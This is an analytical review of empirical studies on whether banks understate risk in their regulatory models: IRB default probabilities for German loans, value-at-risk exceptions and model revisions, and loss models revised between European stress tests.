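Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for IRB loans were too low in every year, while PDs for standardised loans were about right in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards. The German economy recovered after early 2009, so the recession can't explain why the IRB estimates were still too low in 2012. The IRB models were also slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk. However, a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's PD, and the capital requirement depends on the level of the PDs.

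The two groups might still contain different kinds of firms, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of the 45 banks in the same year, where one bank had already moved the loan to IRB and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the same PD, because in Germany, as in most countries, a default on one loan usually triggers default on the firm's other loans. The PD was typically 22% to 29% lower at the bank using IRB, where capital depended on the estimate.

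Comparing PDs for the same borrower addresses the objection that banks adopted IRB first for their safest borrowers. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of this size would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%. The lower estimate of 22% comes from a version that also adjusts for each bank's general tendency to report high or low PDs in a given year.

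Data on losses support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Banks first recorded similar losses on IRB and standardised loans, at 0.51% and 0.49%. After later portfolio-level corrections, losses on IRB loans were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher. In 2013, the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the balance sheets of 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. The increase tended to be larger at banks with more IRB loans, but the correlation was only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance among so few banks.

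### Where the estimates were furthest from defaults

Lowering a PD saves the most capital when the PD is already low. To see whether banks understated PDs more where this saved more capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 annual observations of IRB loans into four groups of equal size by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
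|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the first group, the banks' estimates implied roughly 35 defaults in about 59,500 observations, but more than 300 occurred. This group also had the largest unsecured loans. Using actual default rates instead of reported PDs would have raised the four groups' total capital requirement by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The first group accounts for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion increase. The higher total is a rough estimate and probably a high one, because the five years include a recession.

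Some of this pattern would appear even if every error were unintentional, because sorting loans by reported PD puts borrowers whose risk a bank happened to underestimate into the lowest group. But the highest group should then be full of borrowers whose risk was overestimated, and it too defaulted more often than reported. Comparing the same firm at two banks gives a similar result. The IRB bank's PD was about 30% lower than the other bank's for firms with a PD below the median, but only about 12% lower for riskier firms.

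Banks with less capital understated PDs more. When two banks both had IRB loans to the same firm, the one with the lower capital ratio tended to report a lower PD, by about 2% for each percentage point of difference in the ratio. Understating PDs raises a bank's reported capital ratio, which should make this pattern harder to detect, so the finding is more robust than it may seem. The result matches Colliard's prediction for banks that choose their models strategically.

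Understatement was also greater at banks that earned most of their income from interest, for which capital requirements on loans matter most. Larger banks within the group of 45 understated less, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their requirements. Banks also understated PDs less for the few firms with a public credit rating, about 0.1% of the total. Supervisors can compare a bank's estimate with the rating for these firms, which makes understatement riskier for the bank.

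### What the banks charged

Supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans, and the credit register doesn't record them. Behn and colleagues worked them out from each loan's repayment pattern and the total interest in the borrower's accounts. The average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on standardised loans. For the same firm in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the IRB loan, although the bank reported a lower chance of default.

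Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. It is the only evidence in the study that bears directly on what the banks believed, and it has weaknesses. The comparison within firms uses 1,677 observations, while the one for PDs uses 50,798. The calculated interest rates also look high for corporate loans in years when the ECB's main rate was mostly around 1%, although they closely matched actual rates in a small sample that Behn and colleagues could check. However, an error that affected both groups equally would not create a difference between them.

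A higher rate can also reflect things other than the chance of default, such as a longer loan or a customer with few alternatives. Investors also demand more for loans that tend to default together in a recession, even if the average default rate is the same. Behn and colleagues found little sign that IRB loans were of this kind. They defaulted more often than standardised loans by similar amounts in the downturn and the recovery. The interest rates therefore make it less likely that the banks were mistaken, but they don't show that any particular banker knowingly reported a false PD.

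### Old loans and new loans

The German banks apparently did not lower their PDs once these started to affect capital, which would have been the most obvious way to understate risk. When a portfolio moved to IRB and a bank reassessed an existing borrower, the PD did not change significantly. Banks also needed permission to alter an approved model.

The understatement came mostly from new lending. Behn and colleagues compared IRB loans made in the year before the 2007 reform with those made in the year after it. By 2009, the default rate minus the reported PD was about 0.8 percentage points higher for the later loans, and in 2010 it was about 1 point higher. Standardised loans made in the same two years showed no such difference, which is evidence against a general decline in lending standards just before the crisis.

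Estimates of the probability of default can fall even if the model stays the same, because models for corporate loans can use judgements about a firm's management or competitive position as well as its accounts. If a loan officer leaves out bad news of this kind, the same formula gives a lower estimate, and a supervisor who checks the formula will find nothing wrong. Behn and colleagues suggest this as one possible mechanism, but they did not observe it. Their findings are evidence that estimates get worse once capital depends on them, but not direct evidence that banks swapped one model for another.

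What economists call a winner's curse could explain why PDs on new loans were too low, even if no bank meant to understate them. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a firm's PD and arrive at figures between 0.6% and 1.4%. The bank with the lowest figure offers the best terms and wins the customer, so only its PD enters the register. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. But an optimistic bank would win customers by charging less, and interest rates on IRB loans were higher.

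Banks may also have lobbied for early approval of the models that happened to be most optimistic. The approval process made this difficult, and the difference between loans made before and after the reform is also evidence against it, because an optimistic model should have underestimated the risk of both. A bank could also have preferred models that underestimated risk for safe firms and overestimated it for risky ones, which would save capital while keeping the average estimate correct. That can't fully explain the results either, because the average estimate was too low.

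The last serious alternative explanation is that the rules kept banks from correcting their risk estimates. Banks had to stick to approved models, and supervisors became suspicious if loan officers overrode the results too often, whereas banks could adjust interest rates freely as they learned more. If this were right, more discretion would have produced better estimates. Behn and colleagues tested this by comparing the foundation version of IRB with the advanced version, which also lets banks estimate the loss given default (LGD). Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses, so the gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider where banks had more discretion. However, the differences were mostly not significant in stricter tests. In the last three years, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were also less accurate under the foundation version, possibly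 because a bank that can lower its LGD estimates has less need to lower its PDs.

Other evidence on discretion is divided. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no extra fall in density at banks with approval for the advanced version, although that version usually covered only a small part of the portfolio in their sample. *Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018) uses data from the ECB and European Banking Authority's 2014 review of European banks and attributes the manipulation mostly to the advanced version. Risk weights were furthest below their proper level for domestic loans and for loans to companies and households. Banks usually know much more about these loans than outsiders can, so understatement is harder to detect.

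According to Behn and colleagues, German supervisors may have missed such large errors in the estimates because they assessed hundreds of models one at a time, each with a short record of defaults, whereas the researchers could pool five years of loans from 45 banks. The researchers think their evidence is about equally consistent with supervisors being naive and with their being under the banks' influence. They doubt that supervisors knew about the errors and approved of them, because senior officials later described the models' weaknesses as a problem to be fixed.

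### Evidence in favour of internal models

Regulators introduced IRB partly to encourage banks to manage risk better, and some evidence suggests that it did. Cucinelli, Di Battista and colleagues (2018), in *Credit risk in European banks*, studied 177 Western European banks from 2008 to 2015. Credit risk rose during the economic slowdown, but banks that used IRB contained the increase better than banks on the standardised approach.

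This finding is compatible with the German results, because a bank that builds detailed models may become better at choosing and monitoring borrowers and still report PDs that are too low. The comparisons also differ, since Cucinelli and colleagues compare banks that use IRB with banks that don't, while Behn and colleagues compare loans within the same 45 banks. Supervisors approve IRB only for banks with sound risk management, so some of the IRB banks' advantage may have existed before they adopted the models.

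Internal models may also make banks easier for outsiders to understand. In *Internal Ratings and Bank Opacity*, Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2023) find that when large listed European banks use IRB more intensively, analysts forecast their earnings more accurately and disagree less. The effect is stronger under the advanced version of IRB. If banks were using the models mainly to obscure their condition, analysts should have found forecasting harder. But accurate forecasts of earnings over a year or so don't show whether a bank has enough capital to cover rare losses. Bruno, Marino and Nocera attribute the improvement to the more detailed information about credit risk that banks publish after adopting IRB. A regulator could in principle require every bank to publish that information without letting the bank's model set its capital.

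Behn and colleagues estimate that German banks that adopted IRB also expanded corporate lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and that they favoured firms with low PDs, as the reform intended. Some of those firms may have gained access to credit that the old flat charge had made too expensive. But the banks understated PDs most for these same firms, so they held much less capital against the new loans than the loans' default rates called for. Behn and colleagues don't calculate whether the extra credit was worth having less capital to absorb losses.

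## Changes to value-at-risk models and the losses that followed

A bank can find out within a day that it has underestimated its trading risk, whereas the same mistake with loans may take years to show up. Many large banks publish their value-at-risk (VaR) and the number of days on which they lost more than that amount, known as exceptions. Economists have used these figures to test whether trading models fail more often when a bank is short of capital. They have also searched banks' reports for changes to the models and worked out which ones lowered the capital requirement.

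### Exceptions as a test of honesty

For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions from the published accounts of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013.

If a bank's VaR is accurate, the amount of risk it takes should not affect how many exceptions it has. Suppose a bank's daily trading results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €10 million. An accurate 99% VaR is then about €23 million. If the bank doubles its positions, its accurate VaR doubles too, and it should still have an exception on one day in a hundred. If it instead keeps its original positions but reports a VaR that is 20% too low, it should have an exception on about three days in a hundred. Researchers therefore don't need to know how much risk the bank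 took, whereas the need to know this was the main difficulty with risk-weight density.

An honest model can also fail, so Begley and colleagues split the gap between actual and reported VaR into three parts:

actual VaR − reported VaR = [G(σ realised) − G(σ predicted)] + φ(incentives) + u

Here σ is the volatility of the bank's positions, and G converts volatility into VaR (for a normal distribution, by multiplying by 2.33). The bracket is the bank's forecasting error, φ is the amount the bank subtracts because it gains from a lower figure, and u is noise. Researchers can't observe these parts separately, so they can only count exceptions, which become more frequent as the gap grows, and check whether the count rises when the bank has more to gain.

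To keep forecasting errors out of the result, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes market shocks that hit all banks equally. They measured scarcity of capital by book equity as a share of total assets. A bank that understates its VaR raises its regulatory capital ratio, so that ratio would have been a poor measure.

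In 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged $1.67 billion at these banks. This was only 4.1% of their Tier 1 capital on average, but about half of what they paid out in dividends that year.

### More exceptions after equity falls

Banks averaged 1.17 exceptions in the quarter after their equity was far below its own average, compared with 0.15 after it was far above. In the full regression, a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, against a sample average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low, which would save about $330 million of capital at a bank with the average charge for 2008.

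The link was stronger at banks whose trading was large relative to their equity in early 2006. It was also stronger after a bank's shares had done badly, when new equity is hardest to raise, and in quarters when the whole financial sector was under stress. These results agree with Colliard's prediction that banks choose more optimistic models when capital is scarce.

Comparisons within a quarter don't rule out an innocent explanation, though. A bank that held many mortgage securities in early 2008 could lose money on them, which would reduce its equity. If the securities' prices swung even more in the next quarter, a model that relied on several years of mostly calm data would react too slowly. The bank would then have low equity followed by many exceptions, although nobody had deliberately set VaR low. Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models regularly, and that the result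 holds after controlling for exposure to mortgage securities and for earlier exceptions. The first reply is weaker. Bank of America, for example, stated in its 2008 annual report that its model used three years of history, so each update replaced only a small part of the data.

The timing of the exceptions also leaves room for doubt. Among the observations with the lowest equity, only 29% of quarters had any exceptions. An accurate model with independent daily results should produce at least one in about 47% of quarters, and a VaR that is always 20% too low should do so in almost 90%. The low-equity banks averaged 1.17 exceptions per quarter because the quarters with any had about four each. This pattern looks more like models that were adequate or conservative most of the time and then failed badly than like a VaR consistently understated by 20%. The failures could have occurred because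 the bank had left its volatility estimates too low or because markets had changed faster than the model could adjust.

Begley and colleagues found some evidence that banks with low equity used their discretion to hold down the volatility estimates in their VaR models. A bank with unchanged positions should report a higher VaR after markets have been volatile, but VaR responded less to past volatility at banks with low equity. These banks may instead have cut their positions when markets became volatile, which would produce the same weak response. However, cutting positions should not lead to more exceptions, the days when losses exceed VaR.

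### The fifth exception

Begley and colleagues used the schedule of penalties to separate incentives from bad models more sharply. The fifth exception in a year brings extra scrutiny and the largest single rise in the multiplier, so a bank that has passed this threshold has already incurred much of the penalty and has less reason to be careful. But the quality of its model should not change abruptly between the fourth exception and the fifth.

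Begley and colleagues counted each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. They reasoned that a bank with three or fewer could expect to end the year below the threshold, while one with four to eight could expect to end it above. Banks in the lower group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 2.38 in the higher group. When they kept only banks with two to seven earlier exceptions, which should be more alike, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. After controls for the bank, the quarter and the level of equity, a difference of a little over one exception remained. Low equity also raised the number of exceptions more among banks past the threshold, although this result was only borderline significant in the full sample (p = 0.06).

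The higher group contains 24 observations, compared with 392 in the lower one. Banks with exactly four earlier exceptions also do not fit the argument well. They had not yet incurred the penalty, and with an accurate model they had about a 53% chance of getting through the next quarter without another exception. They had more to lose from one exception than any other banks in the sample, so they should have been the most careful, but they had more exceptions than any group with three or fewer earlier exceptions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just failed four times is probably poor, or that the bank is in a crisis, and either condition tends to last into the next quarter. The threshold test gives some support to the case for strategic understatement, but less than the large difference in averages suggests.

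### Cautious in calm years, wrong in crises

Exception counts suggest that banks do not always understate trading risk. A 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, but Sizova found an average of 0.38 across 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. The Bank of Nova Scotia and Toronto-Dominion averaged less than 0.1. Begley and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Berkowitz and O'Brien of six large US banks, which found that VaR estimates for 1998 to 2000 also tended to be too high.

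Fee income in the daily trading results may slightly exaggerate this caution, but it is unlikely to explain why exceptions occurred at about a sixth of the expected rate between 2002 and 2006. These banks probably held more capital against trading than the rules would have required if their models had been accurate.

However, the number of exceptions varied widely over time. In Sizova's data, banks had about 0.1 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.1 from 2007 to 2010, and 0.2 from 2011 to 2019. UBS had 25 in its worst quarter. The overall average gives little reassurance about safety, because the models overstated risk when banks hardly needed the capital and understated it when losses arrived.

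Both parts of this pattern can arise without banks acting strategically. A model based on past data will overestimate risk after a period of market turmoil and underestimate it at the start of one. *Fortunes of VaR*, an article in the trade publication FX Week, reports that VaR models failed again when markets swung after the start of the war in Ukraine, and that some risk managers felt the resulting capital charges were unjust. Supervisors have sometimes accepted this argument. According to Sizova, authorities including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) disregarded exceptions from the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, as they set that year's capital requirements.

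Incentives could produce the same pattern. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks with few exceptions may report cautiously to stay below the threshold, because crossing it brings extra scrutiny and a sharp rise in the capital charge. When equity runs short, the capital saved by reporting less risk becomes more valuable, and a penalty next year seems less important. On this view, the same bank could have reason to overstate its risk in 2005 and understate it in 2008. Exceptions during a crisis are therefore evidence of deliberate underreporting only to the extent that the banks with the least equity have more of them than their exposures would explain.

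### The 252 disclosed revisions

Exceptions show that a model's risk estimate was too low but not whether the bank had changed the model, so Sizova read the banks' quarterly and annual reports and the risk disclosures that Basel rules require. She recorded each revision of a market-risk model and, where possible, whether it would raise or lower the capital requirement if nothing else changed.

Sizova found 252 model revisions, of which 146 lowered requirements, 96 raised them, and ten had no clear effect. Only Deutsche Bank, Société Générale and Toronto-Dominion tightened their models more often than they loosened them. Credit Suisse reported the most revisions, 36, split almost evenly between loosening and tightening. JPMorgan loosened its models 23 times and tightened them four times. The counts depend partly on how much each bank chose to disclose, so they are a poor basis for ranking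 the banks.

From late 2013, some banks also broke down the quarterly changes in their market-risk RWA by cause, separating the effect of new models from that of new positions. Sizova could use these figures for 11 banks. Model revisions cut the requirement by an average of $126 million in the quarters when they lowered it, and added an average of $52 million in the quarters when they raised it. Only two banks, both Canadian, had larger increases than reductions. JPMorgan, at $331 million, and Citi, at $174 million, raised the average reduction considerably. No other bank averaged more than $82 million.

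In these figures, banks' revisions lowered requirements more often and by larger amounts than they raised them, but that doesn't mean the new models were worse. If VaR was too high in most years, as the exception counts suggest, a bank that only wanted accuracy would also have made more downward revisions than upward ones, and would have had reason to make them larger. This objection is serious, especially for the dollar figures, which begin after the financial crisis, when exceptions were far below the expected rate.

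The timing of the revisions is also mixed evidence. Banks loosened their models most actively just before and just after the financial crisis. Loosening before a crisis is consistent with a model that learns slowly, but also with a bank that thought a penalty was unlikely. Banks switched to stricter models more actively during 2007–08 and in 2020. Capital was scarce in 2007–08, so a purely strategic bank should have loosened its models then. Supervisors may have forced some of the tightening after so many exceptions, and the published reports don't reliably separate forced changes from voluntary ones.

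### What the penalties cost

Sizova compares the savings with the penalty for too many exceptions. She multiplies each bank's reported VaR by the addition to its multiplier and calculates that the penalty averaged at least $11 million of extra capital per quarter. Five of the 17 banks never faced it. She calls the penalty negligible for most banks compared with a saving of $126 million.

The two averages are not quite comparable. The $126 million is an average over quarters in which a revision lowered the requirement, while the $11 million is an average over all quarters, and banks faced a penalty in only about one in ten. When a bank did face one, it must have averaged roughly $110 million, almost as much as the average saving. The periods also differ, since the penalty data go back to 2002. Still, a bank deciding whether to loosen its model has to weigh a saving that lasts until the next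 revision against an uncertain penalty that ends when the exceptions drop out of the yearly count, so the saving usually outweighs the penalty unless the supervisor does more than raise the multiplier.

In 2021 Sizova wrote that the penalties encouraged banks to understate risk, but in the 2022 version of the paper Sizova concludes only that they fail to prevent it.

### Do banks repair a model that fails?

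If the penalties worked, a bank whose VaR had proved too low should be more likely to revise its model, and especially to make it stricter. Sizova tested this. Simply comparing banks' exceptions with their model revisions would be misleading, partly because revisions also affect exceptions. A bank that has recently tightened its model will have fewer of them.

She therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects the number of exceptions but should have no other connection with the bank's decision to revise its model. Her instrument was the past year's US stock market volatility multiplied by an index of the national supervisor's legal powers, such as the power to remove directors or withdraw a licence. The test then uses only the variation in exceptions that this product predicts.

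An additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model in a given quarter and 4 percentage points less likely to adopt a stricter one. Sizova concludes that banks have weak incentives of their own to improve their models and that supervisors are more lenient than the Basel rules intend.

The instrument is open to question, because volatile markets give banks a direct reason to revise their models, whether or not they have had exceptions. Sizova's finding that models became stricter in 2007–08 and 2020 suggests this. A supervisor with strong powers may also order revisions for other reasons, or take longer to approve them. When Sizova adds controls for each quarter, the effects grow to 30 and 10 points. There were only about 27 revisions and 10 tightenings per 100 quarterly observations, so a single exception would eliminate nearly the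 whole chance of either. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it is easier to accept the more modest reading that exceptions do not visibly push banks towards stricter models.

Sizova also found that, in general, quarters with a revision had about 30% fewer exceptions, and quarters with a tightening about 40% fewer, which suggests that many revisions were real improvements. But if the bank was already under a penalty, exceptions were four times as frequent with a revision and five times as frequent with a tightening. Sizova reads this as misreporting that persists where it matters most. It could equally mean that banks in the middle of a crisis tightened their models too little, since a bank that wanted a low VaR would be unlikely to choose a stricter model. The result held when the last quarter of 2008, the most extreme one, was dropped, but the crisis lasted much longer than that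 quarter. Exceptions after such revisions were less frequent in countries where supervisors received more training.

### The US rule change of 2013

In January 2013, the Federal Reserve began enforcing a new market-risk rule that required 30 US banks to measure their trading risk more fully and report it in more detail. Six of them were in Sizova's sample, and the 11 Canadian and European banks served as a comparison. Relative to those 11 banks, the six US banks' exceptions rose by half and their reported VaR fell by about 35%, the opposite of what the rule was intended to do. Sizova takes this as a sign that the rule's added complexity gave banks more room to misreport.

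Understatement alone is unlikely to explain both the fall in VaR and the rise in exceptions. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a 50% rise in exceptions means that VaR fell by only 5% to 7% relative to actual risk. Fatter tails would allow a larger gap, but probably nothing close to 35%, so most of the fall in VaR must have another source. US banks may have traded less, because the Volcker Rule, part of the post-crisis financial reform law, restricted their trading in the same years. Among the US banks, those with the largest trading books before 2013 reported the lowest VaR afterwards but had fewer exceptions than the others, which is what a real reduction in risk would produce.

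A change in the data may also have contributed. Sizova used the ten-day VaR where a bank published it and otherwise multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten. In 2010 all 17 banks published only one-day figures. The 2013 rule required US banks to calculate the ten-day figure explicitly, so the series switches from scaled to published ten-day figures at the date being tested, and banks that publish a ten-day VaR tend to report less risk. The increase in exceptions doesn't depend on this switch and is the better evidence. But exceptions in the sample averaged only about 0.2 a quarter after 2010, and a 50% increase would raise that to about 0.3, still well below the 0.63 that an accurate model produces.

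### Three choices inside the model

Examining a bank's model would be the best way to tell whether a change to it was strategic or honest. Banks keep their models secret but disclose some features. In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) used these disclosures to study three choices that the rules leave to the bank.

Banks can choose which simulation method to use when calculating value-at-risk (VaR). Historical simulation applies past market moves to the bank's current portfolio and takes VaR from the worst results. Monte Carlo simulation uses past data to estimate how volatile prices are and how they move together, then generates random scenarios, including some that have never happened. A bank can calculate VaR directly over a ten-day holding period or scale up a one-day figure. It also chooses how much price history to use beyond the required year.

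The estimates in the table come from the 2024 draft of Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, which covers the same 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. They are the draft's most conservative figures for reported VaR.

| Choice | Reported ten-day VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, alone or combined with other methods | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| One-day VaR scaled up to ten days | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
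| More than one year of price history | at least 50% higher | 38% more |

The most coherent result concerns the simulation method. Banks that use Monte Carlo tend to have a higher VaR and fewer exceptions, as expected if the method captures more of the risk. The 10% estimate compares banks with themselves before and after they switched methods, controlling for conditions in each quarter. It is only weakly significant because few banks switched. Comparisons that drop one of these two controls give 19% to 30%. Mariathasan and colleagues also report that banks moved away from Monte Carlo over time, with fewer than half using it after the financial crisis and fewer than a third by 2020. One reason may be that historical simulation is simpler to run and easier for managers to interpret.

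The result for the holding period is harder to interpret. In theory, scaling up a one-day figure should understate risk when bad days follow one another, but in the data it is associated with a higher VaR. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute this to banks that trade actively, because a direct ten-day calculation assumes that positions stay fixed and so may understate the risk of a portfolio that changes constantly. However, they identify scaling by whether a bank published only a one-day figure, and a bank may not publish every figure it calculates. The 70% drop in exceptions is also suspicious. An exception occurs when a day's loss exceeds the one-day VaR, so the method used to calculate the ten-day figure should not affect the number of exceptions. Banks that publish only one-day figures probably differ from the others in some other way.

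Only Morgan Stanley changed the length of its price history during the sample, from four years to one in 2019, so the estimate for price history compares banks that used longer histories with banks that used shorter ones. VaR was 50% higher at the banks with longer histories, which would normally mean fewer exceptions, but they had more. They may have held riskier portfolios. Mariathasan and colleagues point out that a long history can also lead to more exceptions at the start of a crisis, because it fills the model with calm days. Without 2008 and 2009, the difference in exceptions was smaller and no longer significant. A longer history therefore makes VaR more cautious in some years and less cautious in others. A bank could in principle pick whichever length suits the moment, but the data contain almost no cases of this.

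None of the three choices had much effect on a bank's chance of a penalty. Banks averaged about 0.35 exceptions a quarter, or 1.4 a year, and penalties begin at five a year, so most could adopt a less conservative method and stay below the threshold outside a crisis.

### The choices of poorly capitalised banks

A bank might choose historical simulation to save money, so the choice alone is weak evidence of motive. A link between that choice and scarce capital would be stronger evidence. In the 2024 draft, banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice. They were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than the minimum price history.

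The draft contradicts itself on the holding period. According to its introduction, low-equity banks avoid the direct ten-day calculation, but according to its results section, they avoid the scaled one-day figure. Only avoiding the scaled figure would lower their reported VaR. In a 2019 abstract for *Risk Modelling*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova wrote that scaling and longer histories enabled distressed banks to report lower or less accurate VaR, whereas the 2024 draft treats both choices as conservative. Of the three modelling choices, only the simulation method supports the strategic interpretation without such complications.

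The pattern was different for major revisions, which need a supervisor's approval. Low-equity banks were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that these banks apply for looser models more often and that supervisors reject some of the applications. This remains an assumption because rejected applications are not public. It fits the researchers' finding that low- and high-equity banks choose more similar models in countries with more supervisors per bank.

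The final version of the paper addresses a gap in all these comparisons, which is that a bank with a lenient method and a low VaR might really have less risk, making its method harmless. Merrouche and colleagues report that banks with a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk to the regulator. They also argue that less-capitalised banks tend to choose less conservative methods. If the measure of actual risk is sound, safer portfolios can't explain the low figures. These banks might still have been poor modellers that chose an inexpensive method and did not notice the risks it missed, but the link with low equity makes this less likely.

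## Loss models revised between two European stress tests

Most of the evidence on trading models compares one bank's method with another's. European stress tests make it easier to see how a single bank's model changes, because many of the same banks project their loan losses in successive tests and the results are public. Economists can estimate from one test how a bank's model worked, then calculate what it would have produced in the next.

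### Projecting losses under a known scenario

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates the tests, publishes a baseline forecast and an adverse scenario for each country. Each bank then uses its own models to project three years of losses, assuming its balance sheet stays the same. Supervisors check these figures against their own models and may insist on changes before the EBA publishes the results. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve publishes projections from its own models, which use the same parameters for every bank.

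European banks gain from projecting small losses in stress tests. In 2014, banks whose capital ratio fell below a set level in the test had to raise new capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results to help set each bank's capital requirement for the following year.

A bank also knows the scenario before it submits its projections, so it could run several versions of its model to see which projects the lowest losses. Grundke, Pliszka and Tuchscherer (2020), in *Model and estimation risk in credit risk stress tests*, show that the choices made in building such a model can largely determine the result. Actual losses will rarely reveal that a model was too optimistic, because adverse scenarios almost never occur.

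### Separating loans, scenario and model

*Modeling your stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2024) compares the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. The figures below come from the 2018 working paper of the same title, which the two wrote as economists at the Federal Reserve Board.

Banks keep their loss models private, so Niepmann and Stebunovs approximated them from the published projections of 50 banks. Each bank reports a loss rate for every country where it lends heavily, for every year and for both scenarios. This gives more than 1,600 observations per test for company loans and about as many for loans to households. For each type of loan and each test, they fitted

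log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

where l is the projected loss rate and F combines a country's GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, with weights that differ between countries but not between banks. The bank's α sets the general level of its losses, and its β measures how strongly they respond to the economy. The fitted equations explain between 58% and 70% of the variation in projected losses.

The change in a bank's projected losses can be split into three parts using an equation for each test. For example, a hypothetical bank's 2014 model might project losses of 1% of loans, plus half a percentage point for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. By 2016, the bank has fewer loans and the EBA's scenario is harsher.

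| Invented example | Loans | Rise in unemployment | Model | Projected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 test, as reported | €100bn | 2 points | 2014 | €2.0bn |
| With the 2016 loans | €90bn | 2 points | 2014 | €1.8bn |
| With the 2016 scenario as well | €90bn | 4 points | 2014 | €2.7bn |
| 2016 test, as reported | €90bn | 4 points | 2016 | €1.8bn |

The harsher scenario should have added €0.9 billion to the bank's projected losses, but a new model, which halved their sensitivity to unemployment, removed exactly that amount. Losses therefore fell by a tenth, in line with the bank's loans, and anyone who saw only the two reported figures would attribute the fall to the smaller loan book alone.

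### Lower losses in the year of the test

The table shows total losses for the real banks in the adverse scenario, as Niepmann and Stebunovs calculated them.

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

Losses fell by €75 billion between the tests, from €254 billion to €179 billion. Changes in the banks' loans account for €17 billion of this. With the 2014 models, the new scenario makes almost no difference to the total. The remaining €58 billion comes from changes in the models, so the 2016 losses would have been about a third higher if banks had kept their old ones. (In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs put the figure at 28%, which matches the difference in logarithms.)

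Under the 2014 scenario, the 2016 models give far higher losses than the 2014 models, so they were not more lenient in general. Each set of models gives lower losses than the other when applied to its own year's scenario and loans. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that banks appear to have tailored their models to each test.

Banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario, had they kept their 2014 models, tended to have the largest reductions from model changes. For each 10% that the scenario would have added to a bank's losses, model changes removed roughly 14%. The relationship was stronger in countries that made up more of a bank's lending, where changing a model has a larger effect on the bank's total losses. Weaker evidence suggests that banks responded more when a scenario would have raised their losses than when it would have lowered them.

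Banks may also have revised their models because their borrowers had become safer. To account for this, Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for changes in risk-weight density, holding the mix of countries and loan types constant. The control is imperfect because many banks calculate their risk weights with their own IRB models. If a bank had lowered its default estimates to save capital, its loans would look safer, and the control would remove some of the strategic change along with the real improvement.

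After this adjustment, model changes reduced losses by an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital. For the ten banks that benefited most, the average was 15%. If both are simple averages over banks, model changes must have increased losses at the other 40 banks by about 1.6% of capital on average. Some of the top ten banks probably ranked there because the researchers' equations fitted them badly, so 15% may be too high.

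Banks that used IRB for more of their loans had larger reductions from model changes. But they also faced larger increases from the new scenario, and once Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for those increases, the share of loans under IRB no longer had a statistically significant effect.

The banks closest to their minimum capital requirements improved the accuracy of their models more than other banks did. In contrast, the earlier studies of German loans and of trading risk found that banks with less capital understated risk more. Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest that supervisors watched weakly capitalised banks more closely, which would also explain why stronger banks had more freedom to adjust their models.

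### Objections from the European Central Bank

Christoffer Kok, who worked on stress-test models at the ECB, discussed an early version of the paper in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*. He has some sympathy for the idea that banks behaved strategically but doubts that the evidence supports strong conclusions.

One of his objections is that the fitted equations don't include the point from which a bank's projections start. If few of a bank's borrowers are defaulting when the test begins, its projected losses will start low and probably stay lower for all three years. A recovery between 2013 and 2015 could therefore have lowered a bank's α without any strategic change to its model. Risk-weight density may not reflect such a recovery, because the default estimates behind IRB risk weights are meant to average over good and bad years.

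A recovery could explain much of the average fall in losses, but it explains the pattern across banks less well. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, the EBA designs the adverse scenario as a shock to the baseline, so countries whose economies had improved tended to get milder scenarios. Banks in those countries should have had lower losses from both the milder scenario and the better starting point, so the two effects should have moved together across banks. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that they moved in opposite directions.

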